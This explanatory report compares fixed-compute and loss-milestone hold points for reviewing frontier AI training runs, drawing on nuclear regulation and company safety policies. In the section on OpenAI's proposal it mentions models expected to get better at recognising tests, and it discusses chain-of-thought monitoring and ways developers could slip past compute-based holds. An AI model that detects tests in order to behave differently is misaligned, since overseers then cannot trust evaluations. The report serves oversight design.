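# Fixed-interval and capability-triggered hold points in frontier AI training runs

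## What a hold point is and how one can be scheduled

A hold point is a stage in a project beyond which work may not continue until a named reviewer approves. Nuclear regulators have long used hold points to control how companies build and start reactors. Researchers have proposed similar checks for training frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. The developer would stop partway through training, give a reviewer evidence about the model at that stage, and continue only with the reviewer's consent.

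Somebody has to decide in advance when training must stop, and there are two broad ways to do this. A fixed-interval schedule places hold points at set amounts of computation or time, regardless of what the model can do by then. A capability-triggered schedule imposes a hold when a measurement of the model crosses an agreed value. Nuclear engineers use both kinds of schedule, often on the same reactor in the same month.

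### Hold points in nuclear regulation

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Licensing Process for the Construction, Commissioning and Operation of Nuclear Power Plants* (2023) sets out the usual practice for countries new to nuclear power. A hold point lets a regulator check the result of one activity before the next begins, and is used especially where the next step is irreversible or would make later checking difficult. Typical hold points come before workers pour the first nuclear concrete, before they load fuel, before the reactor first sustains a chain reaction (first criticality), and before each stepped increase in power. The regulator tells the operator about hold points as early as possible, so that the operator can plan around them, and may write them into the legally binding conditions of the licence.

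The guide distinguishes hold points from witness points, where an inspector watches an activity but the operator needs no approval to continue. An emergency exercise is a typical witness point. Similarly, an outside evaluator who tests an AI model during training, but has no say over whether training continues, is at a witness point. The IAEA allows approval at a hold point to come from the regulator, the operator's own organisation, or both, so the reviewer need not be a government. Operators often set their own hold points to keep control of their contractors.

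The Darlington power station in Ontario follows a fixed schedule. Ontario Power Generation (OPG) has been refurbishing the station's four reactors, and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) requires each one to pass four hold points as it returns to service. According to World Nuclear News' *Refurbished Candus make headway towards restart*, the first two come before fuel loading and before the reactor leaves its "guaranteed shutdown state", in which the operator keeps it securely shut down. The third is at 1% of full power and the fourth at 35%. When the CNSC released the third for Unit 1, Nuclear Engineering International reported, OPG could raise power above 1% but no higher than 35%. For every hold point, OPG has to submit a set of completion documents under a protocol that the two organisations draw up for each reactor, according to the CNSC's *How regulatory hold points contribute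 to the safe and successful restart*. For Unit 4, the CNSC issued its *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 2* (2026) on 19 January and its *Letter to Ontario Power Generation regarding Regulatory Hold Point 4* (2026) about seven weeks later, on 7 March. The hold points stay at the same stages however well the reactor performs.

The same reactors also have automatic shutdown systems. Instruments monitor quantities such as neutron levels, temperature and pressure, and if a reading leaves its permitted range, the system shuts the reactor down within seconds, which engineers call a trip. In the IAEA procedure, the operator has to confirm that automatic shutdown works before taking any step that strengthens the chain reaction, and the tests on the way to full power include deliberate trips. The review comes only after a trip, when the operator has to show the regulator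 that the plant can run safely again, and its depth depends on why the reactor stopped.

The power increase at Vermont Yankee, a reactor in the north-eastern United States, is a closer model for a hold in AI training than a trip, which is too abrupt to give a reviewer time to weigh evidence. In 2006 its operator, Entergy, was raising power above the level in the original licence. Engineers worried that stronger vibration could cause fatigue cracks in the steam dryer, a large metal structure that removes water from the steam. Entergy's monitoring plan combined hold points at predefined power levels with performance limits that applied at any level. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) described two limit curves for strain readings on the main steam lines. The Level 1 curve was based on the fatigue limit in the engineering code, 13,600 pounds per square inch, and Entergy had to cut power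 if a reading reached it. The Level 2 curve was based on 80% of that limit, and if a reading reached it, Entergy had to suspend the increase until an engineering evaluation justified continuing.

On 5 March 2006, at 105% of the original power, a measurement on one steam line reached Level 2. Entergy judged it acceptable to stay at 105% while its engineers studied the data, and NRC staff agreed after evaluating the data independently. On 26 March, Entergy finished its evaluation and its case for going on to 110%. The measurement triggered the hold at a point that no timetable had fixed, a fifth below the level at which the engineers expected trouble.

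Vermont Yankee had two advantages that AI developers lack. Its engineers could use a physical model to estimate stress in the dryer from gauge readings, and an engineering code supplied the limit. No comparable code gives the test score at which an AI model becomes dangerous. Entergy could also lower the stress by lowering the power. Stopping training prevents a model from gaining more abilities but does not remove the ones it has, so the developer still has to guard or delete it.

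### What happens in a training run

Training exposes an AI model to data and gradually adjusts the very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that make up the model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines training compute as the total number of operations used in this process. People usually count it in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps on numbers with a decimal point. The paper gives the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need roughly a year to reach 10²⁶ operations, a figure that appears often in AI regulation. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010.

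Most of the compute has traditionally gone into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. The loss is the model's average error at this task. Developers track it on text kept out of the training data, so that memorised passages do not lower it. Loss tends to fall in a regular way as compute grows, a relationship researchers call a scaling law, and lower loss tends to go with greater capability. Because loss is an average over a great deal of ordinary text, though, developers cannot tell from it whether the model has learned to find a software vulnerability.

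Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program until its tests pass, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to count only pretraining compute, partly because later fine-tuning typically added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew apart from one small robotics model. Developers have since put much more compute into RL, which weakens the case for that advice. Their 2024 paper also cited estimates that improvements after pretraining could raise capability as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A schedule that covers only pretraining could therefore leave the reviewer out of the stage where the model gains many of its practical skills.

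Two models trained with the same amount of compute can also differ greatly in ability if one developer has better methods. Effective compute corrects for this. If a new method reaches a given performance with half the operations, a run of 10²⁶ operations with that method counts as 2 × 10²⁶ of effective compute. Heim and Koessler argue that effective compute tracks risk better than the raw count does but is much harder to measure. An outsider can estimate how many operations a group of chips has performed, but converting that count to effective compute requires knowledge of the developer's methods, which companies guard closely.

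During a run, the developer regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Checkpoints are mainly a safeguard against losing months of work to a hardware failure, but they also make hold points practical. Training can stop while evaluators test the saved copy, then resume from the same weights. The main drawback is idle time on expensive chips, which the developer can avoid if it has other work for them. Evaluators can also test a checkpoint while training continues, but they are then testing an older version of the model than the one being trained.

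Those tests, or evaluations, measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer network or guide someone through a dangerous laboratory procedure. The result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance through better instructions, extra tools, additional training or more attempts. A weak result after little elicitation shows only that the evaluators did not find the ability. An early-warning evaluation is meant to give a positive result before the model reaches a dangerous capability. Its alert threshold, the result at which a hold takes effect, is below the dangerous level for the same reason that Vermont Yankee's Level 2 curve was at 80%.

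### From measurement to release

Under every schedule of hold points, work stops when a measured quantity reaches a scheduled value, and a reviewer then examines the evidence and either releases the hold or refuses to. Darlington had a hold at 35% reactor power, and Vermont Yankee had one where strain reached a curve on a chart. A training run might stop after half its planned operations, or when the model completes, say, 40% of a set of hacking tasks.

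The last two steps can be as demanding under a fixed schedule as under a triggered one. A stop at half the planned compute achieves little if the reviewer has no test results to read, so a developer on a fixed schedule still needs evaluations to inform the decision to release, even though they don't cause the stop. Refusal need not end the project. The IAEA notes that a nuclear regulator that finds a significant fault may demand a plan to correct it and make completion of that plan a further hold point. The guide also advises against promising a licensing decision within a set time, since so much depends on the quality of the operator's documents. It recommends that operators submit results in stages so that a reactor does not stand idle waiting for its operating licence. An AI developer with a large share of its chips in one run would have the same worry about idle hardware.

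Fixed-interval hold points have two main variants. In the first, the developer declares the run's planned compute and stops at set fractions of it, such as each 25%. In the second, the developer stops whenever the model's effective compute reaches a set multiple of the effective compute used for the last model a reviewer cleared. Developers can also schedule a stop every few weeks.

Loss milestones are capability-triggered hold points, since loss measures the model itself. Training stops when the loss on held-out text falls to a value on an agreed list. The more direct variant stops training when an early-warning evaluation result reaches its alert threshold.

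In practice, fixed-interval and capability-triggered schedules overlap. A reactor's instruments give continuous readings, and a developer can compute loss almost as often, but a serious evaluation of hacking or biological skills takes days or weeks. A developer with an early-warning schedule therefore has to choose how often to test, and will probably set the tests by compute or by date. If it tests at every doubling of effective compute and the model crosses the alert threshold just after one test, training continues until the next. Both kinds of schedule can therefore allow overshoot, which is the training that takes place between the appearance of a dangerous capability and the start of a hold.

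### Three tests for a schedule

A schedule's value depends partly on whether it catches a fast capability gain. A fixed schedule misses a sharp improvement that happens between two stops, and a triggered schedule misses one when the tests are too infrequent or don't measure the ability that has grown.

A developer may have reasons to avoid a stop, such as a competitor close behind, so it matters whether the developer can manipulate the schedule. The developer normally declares the size of the run, counts the operations and saves the checkpoints, and it often runs the tests too. Heim and Koessler consider compute relatively hard to circumvent, because using less of it generally produces a weaker model, and they point out that outsiders such as cloud providers can check the count without learning trade secrets. Test results are easier to manipulate, since the developer can influence how hard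 testers try to elicit the model's abilities.

The third question is whether states could write the schedule into an international licence, a permission to train that several governments recognise and that inspectors could enforce in each of their countries. Its terms would have to mean the same thing in every country and stay usable as training methods change. Inspectors would also need a way to check compliance without exposing the developer's secrets.

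As of December 2026, no international licence with hold points exists, and existing legal thresholds for compute work differently. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce the risks, but does not have to wait for consent at a set stage of training. Approval before or during training remains a proposal. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a national regulator authorise each large run, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that an international agency monitor national rules. Nuclear regulation does not provide a precedent for an international licence, because the IAEA publishes guidance and does not license reactors. The regulator of the country where a power station stands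 generally decides whether to release a hold point.

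## Hold points at set amounts of compute

Suppose a reviewer last approved a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, and the developer now plans a run of 1.6 × 10²⁷, sixteen times as many. The developer could stop at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the planned operations. Alternatively, it could stop each time the running total doubles, starting from the last approved model's 10²⁶, so the holds would come at 2, 4, 8 and 16 × 10²⁶ operations. Both schedules have four holds, with the last at the end of the run, before the developer trains the model further or puts it to use.

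The table shows when each hold would occur if the chips ran at a constant speed and the whole run took 100 days, not counting any wait for the reviewer. The step is the compute at a hold divided by the compute at the previous hold or, for the first hold, by the compute of the last approved model.

| Hold | 25% schedule: operations | Day | Step | Doubling schedule: operations | Day | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
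| 1 | 4 × 10²⁶ | 25 | 4× | 2 × 10²⁶ | 12.5 | 2× |
| 2 | 8 × 10²⁶ | 50 | 2× | 4 × 10²⁶ | 25 | 2× |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 75 | 1.5× | 8 × 10²⁶ | 50 | 2× |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 100 | 1.33× | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 100 | 2× |

The run passes 10²⁶ operations, the last amount that a reviewer has approved, about six days in. Under the 25% schedule it then continues for almost nineteen more days, to four times the approved amount, before anyone has to look at the model. Each later step multiplies compute by less than the one before, so the reviewer looks most closely at the stretches where the model improves least. Scaling laws give a reason to space hold points at equal ratios of compute instead. Each doubling of compute tends to lower a model's loss by a similar proportion, so going from 1 to 2 × 10²⁶ operations should improve the model about as much as going from 8 to 16 × 10²⁶, although the second jump takes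 eight times the compute.

The weakness of the doubling schedule is that the last gap between holds lasts 50 days and contains half of all the training, which leaves a good deal of room for overshoot. A time limit would fix this. If the developer could train for no more than 30 days without a hold, the example run would gain one stop, on day 80, at 1.28 × 10²⁷ operations.

### How many holds a run needs

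Call the compute of the last approved model C₀, the planned total C_end, and the step between holds r. The number of holds is then

N = log(C_end ÷ C₀) ÷ log r, rounded up to a whole number.

For the example run, C_end ÷ C₀ is 16. A doubling rule (r = 2) gives 4 holds, and a fourfold rule (r = 4) gives 2, on days 25 and 100. A sixfold rule (r = 6) gives 1.55, which rounds up to 2. The first hold comes at 6 × 10²⁶ operations, on day 37.5. The run ends before reaching the next threshold, 3.6 × 10²⁷, so the second hold comes at the end of the run. Without it, the finished model would not be reviewed.

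Dividing a run into equal parts takes many more holds than the doubling rule when the run is much larger than the last approved one. With n equal parts, the first step is (C_end ÷ C₀) ÷ n, so a run sixteen times larger needs eight parts to bring that step down to 2×, while the doubling rule needs four holds. A run a hundred times larger needs fifty parts, while the doubling rule needs seven holds. On small runs, equal parts also put holds at compute levels the reviewer has already cleared. If the new run is only twice the size of the approved one, the 25% hold comes at half the approved compute, and the 50% hold comes exactly at it.

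Each extra hold adds delay. If a review takes a week and the chips stand idle meanwhile, the doubling schedule adds three weeks to the example run, the fourfold rule adds one, and eight equal parts add seven. These totals exclude the review at the end, which delays the model's next use but doesn't interrupt training. There is no formula for choosing r. The choice depends on how much a model can change within one step and how much delay the developer or the regulator will accept.

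The 25% schedule also depends on the developer's plan for the run. If the developer extends the run, every hold it has not yet reached moves later. The developer could also misstate the plan on purpose. Runs may not even have a clear end, because a developer can continue pretraining a finished model. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov infers from loss figures published by OpenAI and Anthropic that both companies probably do this. The doubling schedule works better in these cases because its next hold depends only on the last model the reviewer cleared.

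### Correcting for better methods

Both schedules so far count raw operations. Effective compute corrects the count for better methods:

E = A × C

Here C is the raw number of operations and A is the efficiency multiplier. To find A, the developer picks an older reference method and divides the number of operations it would need to reach the new model's performance by the number the new method used.

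Suppose the developer's methods in the example run have become three times as efficient since the last approval. The planned 1.6 × 10²⁷ raw operations are then equivalent to 4.8 × 10²⁷ operations with the old methods, which is 48 times what the last approved model used, instead of 16 times. The doubling rule now gives six holds, on roughly days 4, 8, 17, 33, 67 and 100. By the day 4 hold, the run has used only about 6.7 × 10²⁵ raw operations, fewer than the approved model used. A reviewer who counted only raw operations would not expect anything new at that point.

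The calculation depends on A, which the developer can only estimate. Measuring it directly would require training a model with the old method at the new scale, which would cost more than the new run. Developers instead compare methods in small experiments and extrapolate, which can give the wrong answer. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many innovations help little in small runs and much more in large ones. He illustrates this with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each token. It might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model in a run of 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵.

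With those invented numbers, a developer that used 1.1 for the example run when the true figure was 4 would place its first hold at 1.8 × 10²⁶ raw operations, expecting the model to be at twice the approved level when it would really be at 7.3 times that level. Davidson guesses that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few months. If they do so at close to full scale, the error should be far smaller.

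The value of A also depends on the performance measure. A method may halve the compute needed to reach a given loss but reduce the compute needed to reach a given programming score by much less or much more. There is no agreed way to combine the values of A for different measures.

Published estimates of the rate of improvement vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of about five to fourteen months. This is equivalent to a central estimate of 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. Nesov's guess for the methods companies began to use in 2026 is about 3 times a year.

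If the new run comes a year after the approved model, the range from 1.8 to 5.3 gives five to seven doubling holds, with the first between day 2 and day 7. A company planning its own tests can tolerate that spread, but a regulator would have to choose one value and defend it.

### What goes into the count

Pretraining compute is simple to count in principle, but operations vary in precision. Chips can work with 16-bit numbers or with shorter, less precise 8-bit ones, and they perform more operations per second with 8-bit numbers. Nesov puts the usual ratio at two to one, and at 4.4 to one for Nvidia's Rubin chips. A developer that switched from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers could raise its operation count without a proportional improvement in its model, so a schedule of hold points based on raw compute has to specify the number format.

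Compute for RL is harder to count, because the model's many attempts at each task also take operations, sometimes more than adjusting the weights does. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, adds later fine-tuning and RL to the compute of the original run. The EU's AI Act also mentions the generation of synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another. A developer that uses a lot of compute to generate synthetic data would reach a threshold sooner under the European wording.

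Adding RL to the total does not guarantee a hold where RL matters. Suppose the example run uses all its 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations on pretraining and the developer then uses another 4 × 10²⁶ on RL. The total rises by only a quarter, so the run never reaches the next doubling hold, at 3.2 × 10²⁷, even though the model could learn most of its practical skills during RL. Effective compute does not help if the developer works out A from pretraining loss, because pretraining loss does not depend on RL, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

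Counting RL compute separately would work better. If the last approved model had 10²⁵ operations of RL, the new model's 4 × 10²⁶ would be forty times as much, and a doubling rule for RL alone would give six holds where the combined total gives none. A simpler alternative is one fixed hold between pretraining and RL, whatever the totals. This would let the reviewer examine the model at a natural break, but it would not limit the amount of RL that follows.

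### The intervals companies adopted

Three companies wrote compute intervals into their early safety policies. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to pause training before a model's capabilities outstripped the company's protections. To know when to pause, it committed to testing for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute or every three months, whichever came sooner, including in the middle of a run. A footnote defines "scaling" to include algorithmic improvements as well as more compute, so the commitment also covered more efficient methods.

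OpenAI chose a shorter step in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023). The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes the company's commitment to evaluate all its frontier models, "including at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs". The tests involved fine-tuning the model for the dangerous skill and scoring it with and without its safeguards. In its first Frontier Safety Framework (May 2024), Google DeepMind aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

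The example run would have four evaluations with a step of 2, two with a step of 4 and two with a step of 6. Anthropic's three-month clock would not add any, because the fourfold rule already calls for tests on days 25 and 100, which are 75 days apart. Between required tests, a model could reach almost four times the compute of the last version tested. None of the three companies gave a strong public argument for its number. The numbers probably differ more because of what each company thought its testing staff could manage than because of any finding about how fast dangerous abilities appear.

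The intervals also set when tests were due, but a developer could keep training while evaluators tested a checkpoint, and had to stop only if a result was bad enough. Under OpenAI's framework, the company could continue developing a model if its risk score after safeguards was "high" or lower, but not if it was "critical". These policies scheduled tests at fixed intervals but used a capability trigger for the hold. In each case, the company reviewed its own results.

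Many other companies wrote similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of them. Nine set out when or how often to evaluate models, and seven gave conditions for halting development. Only six did both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, G42 and Microsoft.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect in October of that year, kept the fourfold step but lengthened the interval from three months to six, counted as six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation. The company explained that the shorter interval would have led its teams to test more often but less thoroughly. A model now needed the full assessment only if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept these rules.

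OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025 and dropped the twofold interval. The new version covers planned releases and systems that substantially advance the frontier. It relies on automated tests that OpenAI can run often, and on deeper investigations to check that those tests measure the right things. It also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework replaced the sixfold rule with a promise to evaluate its most powerful models regularly, and relied more on alert thresholds.

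Part of the reason for these changes is that full evaluations are slow and companies were releasing models more often. A fixed multiple of compute also became a poor guide to when a test was worth running, once much of the improvement came from RL and better tools around the model.

Anthropic's third version, in February 2026, changed the timing and also separated what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. According to the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a developer that paused alone might leave the world less safe, because companies with weaker protections would then set the pace. Anthropic also says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its main instrument is the Risk Report, a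 published assessment of its models and safeguards that outside reviewers are meant to examine. For the industry, Anthropic suggests that one analysis might cover a broad category of models, so that a developer would not need a new one for each release, which is much less strict than scheduled holds in every large run.

Anthropic's 2026 policy still uses effective compute, as a measure of how fast AI is progressing. It treats a doubling of the usual rate of progress as a warning sign if automated research is a plausible cause. In its example, compute and efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double that rate, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year. If a developer held at every doubling of effective compute, holds would come about every four months at the first rate and about every eight weeks at the second. Reviews that take several weeks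 each would be hard to fit into the faster schedule.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, a Chinese news report on his post. These models include some that pushed the frontier of capability, and many used considerably less compute, which undermines schedules based on raw compute. backslashN passes on a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. McCandlish conceded that the disclosure would hurt Anthropic somewhat competitively, since laboratories normally keep these numbers secret.

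Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the reason in an article he published the same day. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, from 机器之心, summarises his argument that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability, so total training compute is now a much poorer guide to what a model can do than its pretraining loss. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier with no single run above 10²⁶ operations, even without limiting the speed of its own research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL use so much of it. Little of that compute has to be counted in the total for any one run.

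The figure comes from Anthropic and covers only that company. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors but has no access to their data. McCandlish also said "most", which allows for exceptions, and did not say which models fall below the line. Nesov thinks several Opus models do and the larger Mythos and Fable models probably do not.

Outsiders had guessed higher. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos model, quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated from Anthropic's overall chip supply that Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations. His figure may still be right. Nesov had estimated 3 × 10²⁶ for the Opus 4 models but has since lowered that figure.

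To apply the figure to the hold formula, suppose the last approved model used 10²⁶ operations and the next one uses 8 × 10²⁵ with methods three times as efficient. The ratio C_end ÷ C₀ is 0.8 and its logarithm is negative, so a schedule in raw compute has no holds. In effective compute, the new model is 2.4 times the approved one, and the doubling rule gives two holds, one five-sixths of the way through the run and one at the end. A developer that improved its methods fast enough could train several generations of models under a raw-compute schedule without stopping and without hiding anything.

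Existing laws have the same weakness. 机器之心 notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations to define the frontier models whose developers have safety duties. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers, and McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

Lowering the starting point would restore holds. A doubling schedule that began at 10²⁵ for every run, regardless of earlier approvals, would give the 8 × 10²⁵ run three holds and the 1.6 × 10²⁷ run eight. The gain would be temporary. If methods improve 2.8-fold a year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵ in a little over two years, or in less than a year and a half at the fast end of the published range. A lower threshold would also cover more university groups and small companies, most of which are far from the frontier.

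Nesov is less worried about compute limits than backslashN, who reads the disclosure as very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Nesov thinks what matters is how much compute the more dangerous abilities need. He guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods have since become three times as efficient, so matching it would still take 10²⁶, which requires a great deal of hardware. If both guesses are roughly right, a schedule in raw compute can still catch the largest models for a while, provided that somebody lowers its starting point as methods improve.

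To know how far to lower the compute threshold, the reviewer needs the multiplier A, which comes from measuring what the model can do. In practice, this has mostly meant measuring its loss. A schedule that keeps up with better algorithms therefore already depends on measuring the model, so the developer could skip converting to operations and set the hold at a value of the loss itself.

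## Hold points at loss milestones

A developer that pauses training when the loss reaches an agreed value doesn't have to estimate how much its methods have improved, because better methods lower the loss sooner and so bring the hold sooner. The schedule is a short list of loss values, such as 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. The list is useful only if the developer and the reviewer measure loss in the same way, on the same text.

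### How to calculate loss

Loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens in a test text:

L = −(1 ÷ N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens, and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token before seeing it. Suppose the text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%. The natural logarithms are −0.69, −1.39 and −0.22, which add up to −2.30, so the loss is 2.30/3, or 0.77. A model that gave every token a probability of 100% would have a loss of 0.

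Perplexity is the same measurement on a different scale:

Perplexity = e^L

The perplexity of the example is 2.15, which means the model's uncertainty was on average equivalent to choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. The formula holds for natural logarithms, which machine-learning researchers usually use, and "log-perplexity" is then another name for loss.

Loss per token depends on how a developer's software, called a tokeniser, divides text into tokens. Suppose the three tokens take up 12 bytes of storage, and a second developer's tokeniser divides the same 12 bytes into four tokens. If both models give the whole text the same probability, one in ten, the second model's loss is 0.58 instead of 0.77, although it predicts the text no better. Bits per byte removes the difference:

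Bits per byte = (L × N) ÷ (ln 2 × B)

B is the number of bytes in the text. Both models score 0.28.

### Why equal steps in loss take more and more compute

Developers rely on the regularity of loss when they plan large runs. They train a series of small models, fit a curve and extrapolate it to the size they want. The online textbook chapter *Scaling Laws* explains that loss plotted against compute is close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude if both axes are logarithmic. A common version of the formula adds a floor:

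L(C) = L_min + k × C^(−b)

C is training compute, and k and b are constants that the developer fits to its own results. L_min is the loss that would remain even after unlimited training, because text is not perfectly predictable.

The table uses invented numbers: a floor of 0.5, k = 0.3 and b = 0.2, with C counted in units of 10²⁶ operations. With these values, the last approved model has a loss of 0.80 at 10²⁶ operations. The days refer to the example run from the previous section, which takes 100 days to reach 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations.

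| Loss | Height above the floor | Compute needed | Multiple of previous row | Day of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 1 × 10²⁶ | – | 6 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 2.5× | 16 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 7.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.1× | 47 |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | 3.2 × 10²⁷ | 4.2× | not reached |
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 2.4 × 10²⁸ | 7.6× | not reached |

Each row lowers the loss by 0.05, but the compute needed rises faster each time because 0.05 is a growing share of the remaining distance to the floor. The run ends at a loss of about 0.67. With a milestone every 0.05, it would pause on days 16 and 47, and the developer would need a final hold at the end, as under the compute schedules.

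If the developer's methods became three times as efficient, the run would reach 0.75 on day 5, after only 8 × 10²⁵ raw operations, and 0.70 on day 16. The list therefore doesn't go out of date the way a threshold of 10²⁶ operations does.

The spacing of milestones is harder to get right because it requires knowing the floor. Under the invented curve, each doubling of compute removes about 13% of the distance to the floor, so a reviewer who wanted a hold at every doubling could set milestones at 0.76, 0.73, 0.70 and 0.67. If the floor were 0.6 instead of 0.5, with the approved model still at 0.80 and b still 0.2, reaching 0.70 would take 32 times the approved compute instead of 7.6 times.

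### Do abilities appear at particular loss values?

A loss milestone makes sense only if loss is connected to what the model can do. To test this connection, Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang trained more than 30 models of different sizes with the same data, tokeniser and architecture for *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They evaluated checkpoints on tasks that included school mathematics problems and multiple-choice exams. Models with the same loss did about equally well, even when one was small and trained for a long time and the other was large and trained briefly.

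On some tasks, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain value, which was about 2.2 for several of the exam and mathematics tests. A common objection is that sudden abilities are a side effect of all-or-nothing marking, but the sudden improvement remained when the researchers used a continuous score instead. The 2.2 is not comparable with the loss figures below 1 that OpenAI publishes, because the text and tokeniser are different.

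The study supports loss milestones within one family of base models. Its largest models were small by today's standards, and the researchers identified the thresholds from the results after training, so a reviewer could not have used them to place a hold in advance. Lourie, Hu and Cho later re-examined existing results for 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that performance improved predictably on only 39% of them. An average over many tasks hides this problem, but a reviewer worried about biological weapons or hacking needs predictions for a few specific tasks.

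### OpenAI's proposal

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the most prominent case for loss as a shared limit in an essay that OpenAI published on 22 November 2026. He describes a base model, the product of pretraining, as a compressor of text with hard-to-predict abilities that developers then bring out with prompts, fine-tuning or RL. OpenAI has tracked loss for years as its main measure of progress on base models, and he published its figures back to GPT-3.5 although they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. The figures measure loss on text from OpenAI's internal codebase that was not in the training data.

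The table gives his values and the ability he links to each. The perplexities assume natural logarithms.

| Model or stage | Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
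| Model given open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | groundbreaking results |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | unknown |

OpenAI had been giving its models open math problems for more than a year before the model with a loss of 0.76 began to solve them one after another. Pachocki thinks deep learning research could change as suddenly, perhaps as early as 2027, if AI systems start finding better ways to pretrain models. He expects AI to help with safety research too, but not fast enough for developers to use all of the acceleration in deep learning research. He prefers a limit on loss to measures of how far a company has automated its work, because the limit would apply whether people or AI systems had done the research.

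He proposes that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until they have met a concrete safety milestone. One example he gives is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second system reads the reasoning a model writes out before answering. He also wants shared rules for testing models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and for challenging the arguments that they are safe, to be in place by the time anyone first uses such a model. He expects these models to be better at recognising tests, and current methods of checking their behaviour to work less well.

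Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a shared measure:

- Developers use different test sets and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- A perplexity score does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- The measure misses progress outside pretraining. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity.
- Nobody knows how low loss can go. As models approach the floor, gains in perplexity will look smaller but will correspond to larger gains in intelligence.

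The last weakness is spacing. If Pachocki is right, milestones 0.05 apart would let a model improve much more between stops late in the schedule than early on.

The second weakness is partly an advantage. An early-warning test can catch a dangerous ability only if somebody has thought to test for it. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and that OpenAI may not be testing for them yet. A loss milestone would still stop the run there, though the reviewer would then have to search widely with little idea of what to look for.

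PYMNTS notes that he did not propose a value for the limit or a date. Choosing a value will be difficult. On Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which value on OpenAI's chart. Mowshowitz thinks the measure is useful but points out that everything about AI models has been improving at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the jump in mathematics is due to lower loss.

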